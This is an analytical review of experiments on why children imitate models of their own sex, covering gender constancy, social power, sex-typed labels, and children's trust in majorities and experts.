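After the choices, the experimenter showed the slides again and asked whether the boys, the girls or both had liked or disliked each object. Correct answers earned tokens that the children could exchange for small prizes. The average score for each type of object was 5.31, presumably out of six, since each type had six objects. Boys and girls did equally well, and neither remembered their own sex's choices better than the other's.

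The boys knew which juice the girls had picked, and that knowledge probably helped them avoid it. This fits the distinction between learning and performance. It also rules out one simple explanation, that the boys followed the boys on the tape because they had not paid attention to the girls. Bussey and Bandura argue that children attend more to their own sex when they have to choose whom to watch. But on the tape, four models of known sex answered in turn about one object at a time, so the children had little need to choose.

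The recall test came after the choice test, so a boy who had just turned down the girls' juice several times might have remembered it better for that reason. But recall was high for all the objects, including the neutral ones, and a child guessing among three answers would have got only about two in six right.

### Boys avoided the girls' choices

Boys and girls differed in the last row of the results. When boys chose between an object picked by two boys and two girls and one picked by four girls, they took the mixed object 93% of the time. Girls choosing between a mixed object and one picked by four boys split almost evenly.

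Bussey and Perry had predicted this. They cite earlier writers who thought that sex roles were more confining for boys, and that adults tend to define a boy's role by what he should not do. A boy who has mostly heard "don't be a girl" learns to avoid whatever girls like, but learns much less about what to do instead. Girls get into less trouble for liking boys' things, so they have less reason to avoid them.

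Status may also matter. Bussey and Bandura point out that people generally regard the attributes they associate with males as more desirable and of higher status. A girl who takes up something male therefore moves towards what her society values, while a boy who takes up something female moves away from it. Grapefruit juice has no status of its own, so if this is the explanation, the children must have already held this attitude and applied it to objects they had no opinion about ten minutes earlier.

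The scoring shows that the boys were contradicting the girls' opinions rather than avoiding anything associated with girls. For half of the objects, the models who answered all said that they *disliked* the object, and the child had to name the one he liked least. On those slides, a boy who was put off by anything associated with girls would have named the girls' object, which counted as agreeing with them. He would have disagreed with them on the other half, for an overall agreement score of around 50%. The boys actually agreed with the girls on only 7% of the slides, and even looked more favourably on a juice because four girls had said they disliked it.

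The boys may have preferred the mixed objects because two male models had chosen them, rather than to avoid what the four female models had chosen. The girls' results weaken this objection a little. Two female models had chosen the mixed objects and none had chosen the masculine ones, yet girls showed no preference for the mixed objects. If two same-sex models were enough to produce the 93% in boys, we would expect them to have some effect on girls too. The boys must have had another motive, and avoidance is the obvious candidate. Bussey and Perry, however, call it debatable whether boys rejected the feminine objects or just gave them a low priority.

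The claim that girls do not avoid boys' choices is less secure. Bussey and Perry predicted that if boys reject feminine things, they should pick the masculine object more often when the alternative is feminine than when it is neutral. The boys did, picking it 90% of the time against a feminine object and 75% against a neutral one. Bussey and Perry expected girls to pick the feminine object equally often against either alternative, because they thought girls did not reject masculine things. But the girls picked it 88% of the time against a masculine object and 74% against a neutral one. By this standard, the girls avoided the boys' choices almost as much as the boys avoided the girls'. The paper neither reports a test of the girls' difference nor discusses it.

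When a masculine object appeared beside a neutral one, though, the girls took the masculine one 51% of the time. Assuming there were 12 girls in the group, the paper's statistics imply a plausible range of about 39% to 63% for the true figure. The girls may have had a mild dislike of the boys' choices that the experiment was too small to detect, but it could not have been nearly as strong as the boys' dislike of the girls' choices. Boys do seem to avoid the other sex's choices more than girls do, at least in a Brisbane school around 1980, but the data don't establish that girls do not avoid them at all.

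The asymmetry is hard to explain if children simply copy what they have stored as belonging to their own sex. In the worked example, if a child takes silence as not choosing, an object chosen by four boys has a ratio of 5, a mixed object has a ratio of 1, and an object chosen by four girls has a ratio of one fifth. The masculine and feminine objects are therefore equally far from the mixed one. Counting alone predicts that boys and girls will mirror each other, so the difference must come from their motives. The social learning account allows for such motives because it includes the rewards and punishments that children expect. But the tape showed nobody being praised or teased, so those expectations must have come from outside the laboratory. The experiment shows how children of nearly nine use a lesson about boys and girls that they have already learned, but not how they learned it.

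### Number, agreement and contrast

The worked example separates three things that might make a group of models influential: how many there are, how much models of the same sex agree, and how much they differ from models of the other sex. The experiments changed more than one of these at a time.

None of these studies tested the number of models by itself. A proper test would show some children one man and one woman who disagree, and show other children of the same age four men and four women who disagree in the same way, using the same objects. A stronger result in the Brisbane experiment than in the Bobo doll study could not be attributed to the number of models, because the studies also differ in the age of the children, the act, the setting and the measure.

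The 1979 experiment varied how much models of the same sex agreed. If the men and women chose between the same two objects and leaned opposite ways, as the theory assumes they usually do, the contrast between the sexes fell along with the agreement. When all four men and none of the women choose an object, the men agree perfectly and the contrast is 100 percentage points. When three men and one woman choose it, agreement drops to 75% and the contrast to 50 points. When two men and two women choose it, there is no majority among the men and no contrast. Children who cared only about agreement would therefore behave much like children who cared only about contrast.

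A fairly small change to the design would separate these two explanations. Three of the four men would choose pineapple in every condition, while the number of women who also chose it would vary from none to three. The men's agreement would stay at 75%, but the difference between the sexes would fall from 75 percentage points to zero. If boys followed the men equally in all the conditions, they would be copying a male majority and ignoring the women. If their preference faded as more women chose pineapple, they would be using the contrast between the sexes, as Perry and Bussey's account requires. That comparison is the most distinctive part of their theory, so it is a pity that this design is missing.

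It is clearer what the Brisbane experiment changed. The models on the tape never disagreed, although Bussey and Bandura group the experiment with the 1979 work as a study of "the degree of modeled consensus". Every boy who gave an opinion of an object gave the same one. Four models always answered, and only the number of boys among them varied, so each additional boy meant one fewer girl. This kept popularity constant, but the experiment can't separate the effect of more boys from the effect of fewer girls.

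It also leaves open how the children interpreted silence. If a boy took the girls' silence about an object to mean that they didn't choose it, then four boys against no girls gives him the ratio of 5 in the worked example. If he noticed that nobody had asked the girls, he knows nothing about their view and should leave his estimate for them at one half, which makes his ratio only about 1.7. That is much weaker evidence that the object is masculine, but it may be all the children had when they went with their own sex about nine times in ten.

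The 1979 experiments are no more useful than the Brisbane one for answering Maccoby and Jacklin's objection about timing, because the children were also eight or nine. In *Influence of gender constancy and social power* (1984), Bussey and Bandura showed groups of male and female models to much younger children, aged 29 to 70 months.

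## Experiments on why children copy models of their own sex

Bussey and Bandura needed very young children because two theories differed on when same-sex imitation begins. Kohlberg thought children had little reason to prefer models of their own sex until they reached gender constancy, usually between four and seven. Social learning theorists thought examples and rewards affect children much earlier, so even a child of two and a half might copy models of her own sex.

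### Whether gender constancy has to come first

A three-year-old girl may know that she is a girl and still believe that she would become a boy if she cut her hair and wore a football shirt. Psychologists usually test for gender constancy, the understanding that one's sex stays the same, with questions such as whether she was a girl when she was a baby, whether she will grow up to be a mother or a father, and whether she could be a boy if she wanted to. Kohlberg thought that a girl can hardly base her tastes on being a girl while she believes she might become a boy.

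Kohlberg thought that once children know their sex won't change, their good opinion of themselves leads them to like others of their own sex. A boy likes other males and the things they do because they resemble him. Social learning theorists said that a boy wants to do boyish things because he gets approval for them. In Kohlberg's account, the boy first knows he is a boy, then wants to do what boys do, and therefore enjoys approval for doing it.

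*The Effects of Sex-Typed Labeling in Conjunction with Sex-Typed Modeling* (Robinson, 1983), a doctoral thesis on toy choice, quotes a later statement of the theory that makes the prediction more exact. According to that statement, a boy's preference for males is limited to other children before age five, and extends to his father and unfamiliar men by six or seven. An experiment in which children under five watch unfamiliar adults is therefore a fair test of the theory.

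Bussey and Bandura (1984) did roughly this in the first experiment of *Influence of gender constancy and social power on sex-linked modeling*. They assessed the gender constancy of 36 children aged 29 to 68 months, and showed them three men performing one set of acts and three women performing a contrasting set. By the worked example's method, three men all doing something that three women all avoid gives a ratio of 4, so these children had nearly as much information about the sexes as the children in Brisbane.

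Boys and girls copied their own sex more than the other (t = 5.06 for boys and 2.71 for girls, where about 2.1 would be significant in groups of this size). They did so at every level of gender constancy. Children with more constancy copied both the men and the women more. On Kohlberg's theory, constancy should make children choosier about whom they copy, but Bussey and Bandura did not find this.

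There is better evidence that children can prefer same-sex models without gender constancy than that constancy has no effect on the preference. Children who lacked constancy still copied their own sex, which contradicts Kohlberg's theory. But some groups in Bussey and Bandura's 1984 experiments contained only three or four children, and they would have needed many more to show that constancy doesn't strengthen the preference. The link between constancy and copying in general may be due to age, since older children are more likely to have reached constancy and are also better at remembering and performing a series of acts.

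A weaker version of Kohlberg's theory survives, in which a child needs to know only her own sex and that of the models. Maccoby and Jacklin had already suggested something like this in 1974. According to Robinson, they accepted that constancy might speed up the process but denied that it was necessary. They later found that children as young as 33 months directed more of their social behaviour, both friendly and hostile, at playmates of their own sex.

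Constancy may also affect children's attitudes to activities. *Gender and computers. II*, a 1995 study of children aged five to nine, examined attitudes to computers, which people then thought of as a male interest. The researchers predicted that a girl would be less keen on computers only if she had reached constancy and also knew a lot about the stereotypes. They found this, especially in girls whose constancy had recently increased. A girl who knows that computers are supposed to be for boys may not be put off much until she realises that she will always be a girl. Because the study examined attitudes to an activity already seen as male, rather than imitation, it doesn't conflict with the finding that much younger children copy their own sex.

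### Whether same-sex imitation starts early enough

The 1984 result also weakens Maccoby and Jacklin's argument that same-sex imitation appears too late to explain why boys and girls play differently at three or four. Bussey and Bandura found same-sex imitation in a group whose youngest children were under two and a half.

Some differences between boys and girls seem to start even earlier. *Gender labeling and the adoption of gender role behaviors* tested whether 43 children aged 21 to 40 months could tell males from females in pictures of children and adults. Those who could averaged 30 months old, and those who could not averaged 26. As the researchers expected, the children who could tell them apart played more with others of their own sex, but contrary to expectation, they did not choose more sex-typed toys.

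A child who can't tell men from women can't selectively copy men. So if toy preferences don't depend on that ability, they probably don't come from same-sex imitation. This inference is uncertain because a toddler who can't tell men from women in pictures may still be able to tell her mother from her father.

Robinson describes a study by Judith Blakemore and colleagues (1979) that suggests the same thing. Two-year-olds in the study preferred toys that adults consider right for their sex, but only the four- and six-year-olds could sort the toys into piles for boys and for girls. The two-year-olds therefore can't have been following a rule about which toys are for which sex. Their parents may have been following one, since Beverly Fagot watched families with two-year-olds at home and found that parents responded more warmly when a child's play suited the child's sex.

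Same-sex imitation starts early enough to contribute to many of the differences that interested Maccoby and Jacklin, but probably too late to shape the first preferences for dolls or cars.

The first experiment of 1984 gives about equal support to two of the three claims about what it means for children to copy their own sex. The men resembled the boys and all behaved alike, so a boy who copied them could have been responding to their resemblance to him or following the majority. The experiment gives less support to the third claim, that children go by labels they already know, provided that the children had no views about these particular acts beforehand.

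### Acts that children had learned but did not perform

Bussey and Bandura also asked the children to show what the models had done. The children could reproduce the acts of men and women equally well, so they had watched and remembered both, although when left to themselves they had mostly copied models of their own sex.

This counts against an explanation that Walter Mischel, another social learning theorist, gave in 1970. Mischel thought children paid more attention to models of their own sex because other people had rewarded them for doing so, and remarked that "Boys do not learn baseball by watching girls". If attention explained the 1984 results, the boys should have remembered less of what the women did. Attention might still matter outside the laboratory, where children can choose whom to watch.

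Bandura's 1965 experiment is the best-known demonstration of the same gap between learning and performance. Children who had seen a model punished held back from copying the model's acts, but reproduced them when offered rewards. Macmillan's psychology textbook compares the result with Edward Tolman's work on latent learning, in which rats that had explored a maze without finding food ran it efficiently once there was food at the end, because they then had a reason to use what they had already learned.

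Bandura's model was a man, and in free play the girls copied him less than the boys did. Most of that gap disappeared when Bandura offered the children rewards for copying the model.

In the 1965 experiment, the children had an obvious reason not to copy the model, because they had seen the model punished. In the first 1984 experiment, most children didn't copy the other sex's acts, even though they had seen no one punished. They must have already had a reason before the experiment, and the recall test can't show what it was. Kohlberg could say that a boy remembers the women's acts but values them less, while a social learning theorist could say that he expects less approval for copying them.

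### Models who control the rewards

If children copy their own sex because they expect rewards for it, they might copy the other sex when the other sex has the rewards. In 1963 Bandura, Ross and Ross tested this idea with nursery-school children, as part of a dispute about why children identify with their parents.

The anthropologist John Whiting thought a child competes with an adult for affection, attention, food and care, loses, and comes to identify with the adult who gets what the child wanted. His theory extended Freud's account of a boy's rivalry with his father. The rival social power theory held that the child copies whoever controls these resources, whether or not anyone else is enjoying them. It predicted that boys would copy a powerful woman and girls would copy a powerful man.

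One experiment put a child in a room with a man and a woman, one of whom controlled attractive toys and treats. In some sessions this adult shared them with the other adult and ignored the child, so that the child would envy the adult who received them. In others the child got the treats and the other adult got none. Both adults then behaved in distinctive ways, and the children mostly copied the one who had controlled the treats. Envy of the adult who received them had much less effect. Children also imitated the other sex more when an adult of that sex controlled the treats, and this effect was larger in girls than in boys.

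In the first experiment, each child saw only one man and one woman, and so had little evidence that the two were acting as men and women usually do. For their second experiment in 1984, Bussey and Bandura made it harder for the models' power to outweigh their sex in determining whom children copied, by showing 32 children groups of men and women who again behaved in contrasting ways. Beforehand, some children saw the men in control of toys and treats, some saw the women in control, and some saw neither.

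The boys copied the powerful women almost as much as they copied men, about 18 acts compared with 21. The girls changed less, and Bussey and Bandura concluded that power produced cross-sex imitation in boys but not in girls. They had not expected this difference, and suggested that boys and girls face different pressures about how to behave and that boys grow up to find power more attractive.

The difference between boys and girls may not be real, though. Girls were more willing to copy models of the other sex in the 1963 study, but boys were more willing in the 1984 study. Some of the groups were so small that one or two unusual children could have produced either pattern.

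A safer conclusion is that a model's power can compete with the model's sex in influencing whom children copy. Controlling the toys did not make the women resemble the boys any more. All the men still did one thing and all the women another, so the ratio in the worked example would not change either. Neither the resemblance claim nor a simple count of what men and women do explains why boys copied the women so much. Expected rewards explain it better, because a child may think it wise to behave like people who hand out treats.

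The result also limits what we can infer from the Brisbane boys' avoidance of the girls' choices. Those boys were nearly nine and were rejecting other children's tastes, whereas much younger boys were willing to copy grown women who had something to offer.

### Shared rewards and the fear of disapproval

Social learning theorists think a model's sex is useful to children mainly because it helps them predict what will happen to them. In 1976, Bussey and Perry tested how prediction affects imitation by varying whether children shared a model's rewards and punishments. Children copied the model more when the model's outcomes were a good guide to their own.

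This supports the reasoning behind the majority claim. It can also be reconciled with the resemblance claim, since a child may treat likeness as a rough sign that two people will get the same treatment. But the 1976 experiment shows only that shared rewards can increase copying, not that they are why boys copy men.

Experiments that changed who was watching provide better evidence on that point. Robinson describes one from 1963 in which Willard Hartup and two colleagues gave nursery-school children a dull neutral toy and an attractive toy meant for the other sex. Boys avoided the attractive toy more than girls did, especially when an experimenter was in the room. In a 1979 study by Lisa Serbin and colleagues, three- and four-year-olds played with the other sex's toys most when they were alone and least when a child of the other sex was there.

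The toys and the child's knowledge of which sex they were meant for stayed the same whoever was present, and only the chance that somebody would disapprove changed. The children were choosing toys and had no model to copy, so the studies show why a child might hold back from copying a model of the other sex, but they do not measure that copying directly.

### The act itself

In 1977 Russell Barkley and three colleagues reviewed 81 studies of children's imitation and found that only 18 supported the idea that children copy their own sex more. Maccoby and Jacklin had earlier counted seven out of 20. These counts are low for a general rule but higher than chance would produce. If there were no effect, and a study counted as support only when it passed the usual two-sided 5% test, about two of the 81 would have supported the idea by chance. Journals' preference for positive results may explain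 some of the excess. Barkley and his colleagues concluded that the idea had some validity but could not by itself account for the sex differences in imitation.

Their own experiment varied both the model's sex and whether the model's play was masculine or feminine. The kind of play predicted what boys and girls copied better than the model's sex did. This supports the labelling claim, that children copy acts they already think are right for their sex, and it may explain why so many of the 81 studies failed. If the act matters more than the person, a researcher who varies only the person will often find little effect.

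A model's sex can still affect whether children copy an activity strongly associated with one sex. In two experiments that Robinson summarises, Wolf (1973 and 1974) showed children a boy or a girl playing with a toy usually associated with the other sex from the child watching. Boys later played longer with a toy oven if they had seen a boy play with it, and girls played longer with a truck if they had seen a girl play with it. The second experiment, with a doll and a fire engine, gave the same result. These results agree with Minami's findings in kindergarten children and count against the view that children go only by whether an activity is labelled as being for boys or for girls.

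### Toys "for boys" and toys "for girls"

Adults can also tell children directly which toys are for boys and which are for girls. Robinson's own experiment compared the influence of such labels with that of a model's sex in 144 children aged three and four. He showed boys photographs of two toy cars, one yellow and one black, and girls photographs of two similar dolls with different hair. Every child also had a turn with a round balloon and a long one.

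For most of the children, the experimenter pointed to one toy and said it was for girls, pointed to the other and said it was for boys, and checked that the child had understood. The child then watched a 35-second videotape of a boy or a girl playing with one of the toys, or of a dog with a ball, and pointed to the toy he or she liked best. The table gives the results for the cars and dolls when the experimenter had labelled them.

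| What the child saw on the tape | Chose the toy labelled for their own sex |
|---|---|
| Own-sex model with that toy | 15 of 16 |
| Other-sex model with that toy | 14 of 16 |
| Own-sex model with the other toy | 14 of 16 |
| Other-sex model with the other toy | 13 of 16 |
| A dog with a ball | 30 of 32 |

In the third row, the label and the model pointed to different toys. For example, a boy heard that the black car was for girls and then saw another boy enjoying it. Only two of these 16 children chose the toy that the model had played with. Across the whole table, 86 of the 96 children followed the label.

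When the experimenter gave no labels, 10 of 16 children who had seen a child of their own sex play with a toy chose that toy, as did 10 of 16 who had seen a child of the other sex play with it, so the model's sex had no visible effect. However, groups of 16 are large enough to reliably detect only gaps of around 50 percentage points or more, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest preference for one's own sex. The labels produced a gap larger than that, so it is reasonable to say that they mattered far more than the sex of one model.

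The labels worked as well on the cars and dolls as on the balloons, although Robinson had expected them to work better on the balloons, because children already had ideas about who cars and dolls were for. When there was also a model, 56 of 64 children followed the labels in each case. Boys who presumably thought of cars as boys' toys rejected a car because a woman had just told them it was for girls.

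The procedure made the labels more likely to influence the child's choice. An adult had said which toy was for whom and made the child repeat it, so a three-year-old might well have thought that the right answer was to point to "his" toy. He also gave up nothing by refusing the other toy, since he could have a nearly identical one. Wolf's experiments measured how long children played with the inappropriate toy, which gave a model more opportunity to reduce a child's reluctance.

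Robinson asked the children to explain their choices and took their answers as evidence that they were following the labels. He reports that 76% of the answers were either that the toy was for the child's own sex or that the child liked it best. This figure combines two very different reasons, so it doesn't show how many children gave the first. Nancy Eisenberg and colleagues had found in 1982 that children often mentioned sex when explaining why other children would like a toy, but almost never when explaining why they liked one themselves.

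The effect of labels is unlikely to come from Robinson's procedure alone, because other experiments found it too. For a master's thesis, *Children's Performance on and Attraction to an Activity*, Montemayor (1972) described the same activity to different children as masculine, feminine or neutral. According to Robinson's account of the version published in 1974, children did best when the label suited their sex. *Pink gives girls permission* (Weisgram, 2014) lists several later studies in which preschool children were more interested in unfamiliar objects labeled as for their own sex. One group of researchers called children's avoidance of toys labeled for the other sex a "hot potato effect", because children dropped even attractive toys when they learned the label.

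Montemayor also found that boys and girls were equally strong in approaching suitable activities and avoiding unsuitable ones. That differs from the Brisbane result, where girls showed little sign of avoiding what boys had chosen. A girl may take an adult's statement that something is for boys to mean that she shouldn't have it, whereas seeing four boys choose grapefruit juice shows her only that they like it. But the evidence is mixed. In a 1971 study of sixth-graders, labels changed which tasks the boys chose and how long they worked on them but made no difference to the girls.

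### Why one label can outweigh one model

John Masters and colleagues had already compared labels with models in 1979, and they too found that labels had more influence. Their explanation, which Robinson adopted, is very close to the one Perry and Bussey published that year. A child who sees one boy playing with a balloon has too small a sample to judge whether balloons are for boys. With a label, he knows at once and has less room to explain away what he has seen.

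If this explanation is right, a label and a majority give a child the same kind of information, and the results are consistent with that. About 90% of Robinson's children followed the label, and the Brisbane children followed their own sex about 90% of the time after seeing four boys prefer one object and four girls another. The Brisbane children were roughly five years older and the tasks were different, so the match may be a coincidence, but one sentence from an adult does seem able to influence children as much as a whole group of models.

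Robert Liebert and two colleagues came closest to combining the majority and labelling claims in 1971. They told children which toys boys and girls preferred, without showing them anyone making a choice. The children changed their own choices to match the preferences of their own sex and ignored those of the other. This supports the majority claim, because the children were responding to what others of their sex supposedly liked, and also the labelling claim, because they were told in words which sex each toy was for.

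Robinson's experiment supports the labelling claim more clearly, but it isn't evidence against the majority claim, because no child in it saw a majority. To find out which matters more, an experimenter would have to tell a boy that a toy is for girls and then show him four boys choosing it and four girls refusing it. If he avoided the toy, the label would have influenced him more than the majority did. If he took it, he would be treating the label as a claim about boys and girls that he could check for himself.

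## Later experiments on gender, majorities and children's choice of models

Perry and Bussey's argument depends on children seeing several models of one sex who agree with each other and differ from the other sex. In the main experiments since about 1990, researchers have mostly studied these conditions separately. Some show a child one male and one female who disagree, and others show a group with one dissenter and ignore the sex of its members. Most of these researchers write "gender" where earlier psychologists wrote "sex".

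### Toddlers who watched three boys or three girls

The youngest children in Bussey and Bandura's 1984 experiments were 29 months old. Hanna (1995), in *Preferential same-sex imitation by toddlers*, tested 60 children aged 18 months and 60 aged 24 months. Ninety-six of them watched a videotape of either three boys or three girls doing particular things with some objects, and then received the objects. The other 24 received the objects without seeing a tape, as a baseline for how often toddlers did these things anyway.

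Toddlers of both ages did more of the acts after watching the tape. Hanna reports an effect of the models' sex only for the 18-month-old boys, who copied boys more than girls and started sooner.

It would be odd for this preference to appear at 18 months and disappear by 24. Hanna had four groups (boys and girls of two ages), and if the models' sex made no difference, at least one of four tests at the 5% level would still come out positive about 19% of the time. The groups were also small. If Hanna divided the children evenly, about 12 of these boys saw boys and 12 saw girls. The boys were younger than most children who can sort pictures into males and females, although infants notice differences between male and female faces well before they can name the sexes.

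The 18-month-old boys also copied boys more when the object was a hammer or a collapsible cup, but copied girls more when it was a doll. The doll result is the reverse of what Wolf found in older boys, who played longer with a toy oven after seeing a boy play with it. It doesn't fit the labelling claim well either, since a boy who already thought of dolls as girls' toys should have ignored the doll whoever was holding it.

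The other three groups showed no effect, but this is weak evidence against same-sex imitation because each toddler saw models of only one sex. By the method of the worked example, the ratio is 1.6 when a child sees three boys all do something and sees no girls. It would be 4 if the child also saw three girls decline to do it.

### One boy and one girl who like different things

Shutts, Banaji and Spelke (2009), in *Social categories guide young children's preferences for novel objects*, ran two experiments, each with 32 three-year-olds, in which they showed each child one male and one female at a time. For example, the child saw a photograph of a girl beside a picture of an unfamiliar toy and heard a recording of her saying that "spoodle" was her favourite thing to play with. The child then saw a photograph of a boy, who preferred "blicket". The experimenter asked whether the child would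 rather play with spoodle like Mary or blicket like Kevin. Other trials used unfamiliar foods, games and clothes.

This procedure drew much less attention to sex than the Brisbane one. The experimenter never mentioned boys or girls and never said "he" or "she". In half of the trials the names were gender-neutral, such as Jordan and Bailey, and in the first experiment both voices in a pair came from children of the same sex. A three-year-old who used the models' sex therefore had to notice it without help.

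The children chose what their own sex liked 69% of the time in the first experiment and 66% in the second. The effect sizes were d = 0.91 and d = 0.71, where d is the average distance from an even split divided by the spread of the children's scores. Psychologists usually call a d of 0.8 large.

Other kinds of similarity had less consistent effects. All the children were white, and they chose what a white child liked over what a black child liked 56% of the time, which was not reliably different from chance. They lived in mostly white neighbourhoods and may have had little practice in using race to tell people apart. When choosing between a child and an adult, they followed the child 64% of the time. So if children copy people who resemble them, they do so only for some kinds of resemblance.

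Girls followed their own sex more often than boys did, by 74% to 61% across the two experiments. In the Brisbane experiment, by contrast, boys seemed more determined to avoid the other sex's choices. The two findings may be compatible, because a girl who took Mary's toy was also refusing Kevin's, and Shutts and colleagues could not tell whether she was drawn to Mary's choice or avoiding Kevin's.

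The children didn't seem to know what had influenced them. In the first experiment, the experimenter reminded them of a time when they had picked the same thing as a child of their own sex and asked why they had chosen it. About half gave no useful answer, most of the others said they liked it, and none mentioned the other child. Three-year-olds are bad at explaining themselves, so this is weak evidence about how they decided, but it does suggest they were less likely to have guessed the purpose of the game and played along.

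These experiments are consistent with Perry and Bussey's criticism of single-model designs, because each child had a male and a female to compare. They suggest that one model of each sex is enough, as long as the two disagree.

The size of the effect is close to what the worked example would give. A girl who has seen one girl choose spoodle would estimate that two girls in three prefer it, and would pick it 67% of the time if her choices matched that estimate. After four girls had chosen the same thing, the estimate would be 83%, and the Brisbane children followed their own sex slightly more often than that. This match does not show that children keep such a count, because they show about the same preference when a count of what boys or girls do could not help them.

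### When one model knows more than the other

In *Visual access trumps gender in 3- and 4-year-old children's endorsement of testimony*, Terrier, Bernard and colleagues (2016) told stories about a man and a woman, represented by toy figures, to 88 Swiss children aged three and four. Both figures looked into a box. One then said it held a ball, and the other said it held a book. The children believed the figure of their own sex 64% of the time, an effect size (d) of about 0.5 when calculated from the reported average and spread.

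A boy might reasonably take another boy's favourite toy as a guide to what he would enjoy or be allowed to enjoy, but he has no similar reason to think that men are better than women at recognising a ball. Three- and four-year-olds probably have a mild general preference for their own sex and rely on it when nothing else distinguishes two people. This supports the resemblance claim more than the idea that a model's sex matters only as information about approval.

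This preference was easy to overcome, however. In a second experiment, with 85 children, a wall stood between the box and the same-sex figure, so only the other figure could look inside. The children believed the same-sex figure only 21% of the time, and three-year-olds did so no more often than four-year-olds. In a third experiment, with 53 children, only the same-sex figure could look inside, and the children believed it 82% of the time. In both experiments, then, the children believed the figure that could look inside about four times in five, whatever its sex.

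The comparison was slightly biased against sex as a cue, because the experimenter pointed out the wall and said which figure had looked in the box, but did not draw attention to one being a man and the other a woman. Even so, the gap of about 60 percentage points between the second and third experiments is too large for this difference in emphasis to explain.

Children can also give more weight to a speaker's past accuracy than to the speaker's sex. *Expertise in unexpected places* (Boseovski, Hughes and Miller, 2016) describes a 2013 experiment by Taylor in which children aged four to seven heard a man and a woman name familiar things, such as a rabbit. Sometimes only one of them got the names right. When they later gave different names for an unfamiliar object, the children believed the one who had been right before, whatever that person's sex. If both had been right, or both wrong, the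 children tended to believe the speaker of their own sex.

### Boys who know ballet and girls who know football

In their own experiment, Boseovski and colleagues told 96 American children, aged four to eight, stories about children who departed from gender stereotypes. In some stories, a boy had taken many ballet or sewing classes and a girl was a beginner. In others, a girl knew a lot about football or construction and a boy knew little. The two disagreed in each story about something, such as which needle to use for making a shirt.

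When asked who was right, 79% of the children chose the girl who was an expert over the boy who was not. Most of the exceptions were boys. Every girl aged six to eight chose her, but boys aged four and five did not do so reliably more often than chance. Most children in every group also believed the boy who knew about ballet or sewing.

The experimenters then asked which of the two the child would rather learn from. The published tests imply that the following numbers of children chose the expert.

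| Children | Expert was a boy (ballet or sewing) | Expert was a girl (football or construction) |
|---|---|---|
| Boys aged 4–5 | 23 of 24 | 15 of 24 |
| Girls aged 4–5 | 16 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| Boys and girls aged 6–8 | 45 of 48 | 46 of 48 |

Four- and five-year-olds strongly preferred an expert of their own sex, but were almost evenly split when the expert was of the other sex. Nearly all six- to eight-year-olds chose the expert in both cases.

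Perry and Bussey found in 1979 that eight-year-olds follow adults who behave typically for their sex, but in the later study children of that age did not discount a boy who does ballet, and they liked the untypical experts about as much as the typical ones. The two results could both be right, because the later one concerned learning and the earlier one concerned performance. In the later study, the experimenters asked whom the child would learn from *if* he wanted to learn to sew, and a boy can trust another boy's advice about sewing without intending to sew.

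Boseovski and colleagues also summarise two experiments by Ma and Woolley (2013). A man and a woman gave conflicting accounts of what unfamiliar objects were for, and children of four and six tended to believe the adult of their own sex, whether the object was blue, pink or neutral. When the children could choose whom to ask, however, more of them followed the colour stereotype and asked the woman about pink objects and the man about blue ones.

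Shenouda and Danovitch (2013) used puppets dressed as mechanics and nurses, some in jobs less usual for their sex. American children aged three to five mostly judged what a puppet knew by its job. Egyptian children relied more on its sex, especially when the mechanic was female. The finding that children give expertise more weight than sex may therefore not hold everywhere.

### Trust in people who agree

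Researchers who study how young children respond to majorities usually don't examine the role of sex. In *Going With the Flow*, Corriveau, Fusaro and Harris (2009) showed 32 children aged three and four a film of four women and three unfamiliar objects. When a voice asked for the "modi", three of the women pointed to one object and the fourth pointed to another. The children then said which object they thought was the modi.

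Three-year-olds sided with the majority 67% of the time and four-year-olds 70%, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among three objects (d = 1.41 and 1.86). The children might have gone by the number of fingers pointing at each object, so Corriveau and colleagues repeated the experiment with 33 more children and only three women. The dissenter now pointed with both hands, so both of the objects the women chose had two hands pointing at them. The children still sided with the majority, 63% of the time at age three and 80% at age four.

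The women's earlier disagreement also had a lasting effect. After all but one of the majority had left, the remaining woman and the dissenter gave different names to new objects. Over 11 questions about whom to ask, whose name to accept and who was better at naming things, the children favoured the woman from the majority between 61% and 65% of the time. The paper gives effect sizes of roughly 2 to 3, but the averages and standard errors it reports imply values between about 0.7 and 1.3, which are still substantial.

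These results support one assumption of Perry and Bussey's theory, that young children notice how far people agree. Their own participants in 1979 were eight or nine, but Corriveau and colleagues show that children can notice agreement at three.

Corriveau and colleagues' results also support another explanation for Perry and Bussey's second experiment, that children distrust an eccentric of either sex. In the films, children trusted a woman less simply because she had disagreed with other women, so they could not have been comparing women with men. However, an object such as a modi has a correct name, so agreement is evidence about who is right, whereas liking pineapple juice can't be a mistake. Children might still rely on agreement in matters of taste because it works for names.

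Terrier and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Bernard and two colleagues in which preschoolers gave more weight to someone's past accuracy than to a consensus.

Chen, Corriveau and Harris (2012) came closer to combining agreement with group membership, though they studied race, not sex, in 136 European American and Taiwanese children aged four to seven. At first, the children followed a group of people who agreed with each other over a lone dissenter, even when the group was of a different race. This preference disappeared when only one member of the group remained with the dissenter.

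If children respond to sex as they do to race, four women who agree could sway a boy while all four are present, but he would not go on trusting any one of them afterwards. The comparison is uncertain because the three-year-olds in the experiments by Shutts and colleagues paid much less attention to race than to sex.

### Three models or one model acting three times

When children copy a group more than a single person, they may be responding to the number of people or to the number of repetitions, because four men who choose pineapple juice also show the choice four times. Perry and Bussey's theory requires that children respond to the number of people, so a father who cooks every night still counts as one man.

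Haun, Rekers and Tomasello (2012), in *Majority-Biased Transmission in Chimpanzees and Human Children, but Not Orangutans*, separated the number of children demonstrating a choice from the number of times it was demonstrated. They built a box with three coloured sections, each with a hole in the top. A child who dropped a ball into a hole received a chocolate drop. Sixteen two-year-olds each watched four children they knew. Three of the four used the same section once each, and the fourth used a different section three times in a row. Each of these two sections had therefore produced three chocolates, and nobody had used the third section.

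After a five-minute wait, each two-year-old got three balls. They dropped 56% of them into the section that three children had used, 33% into the section that one child had used three times, and 10% into the unused one. In a second experiment, 14 other two-year-olds watched two children, one of whom used a section three times and the other a different section once. These two-year-olds dropped 55% of their balls into the section used three times and 31% into the section used once.

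It helps to compare these figures with two simple rules a child might follow. The child could copy one of the other children, chosen at random, or copy one of the ball drops, chosen at random. The table leaves out the balls that went into the untouched section.

| Rule | Three children once each, against one child three times | One child three times, against one child once |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a random child | 75% for the three children | 50% for the child with three drops |
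| Copy a random drop | 50% | 75% |
| What the two-year-olds did | 63% | 64% |

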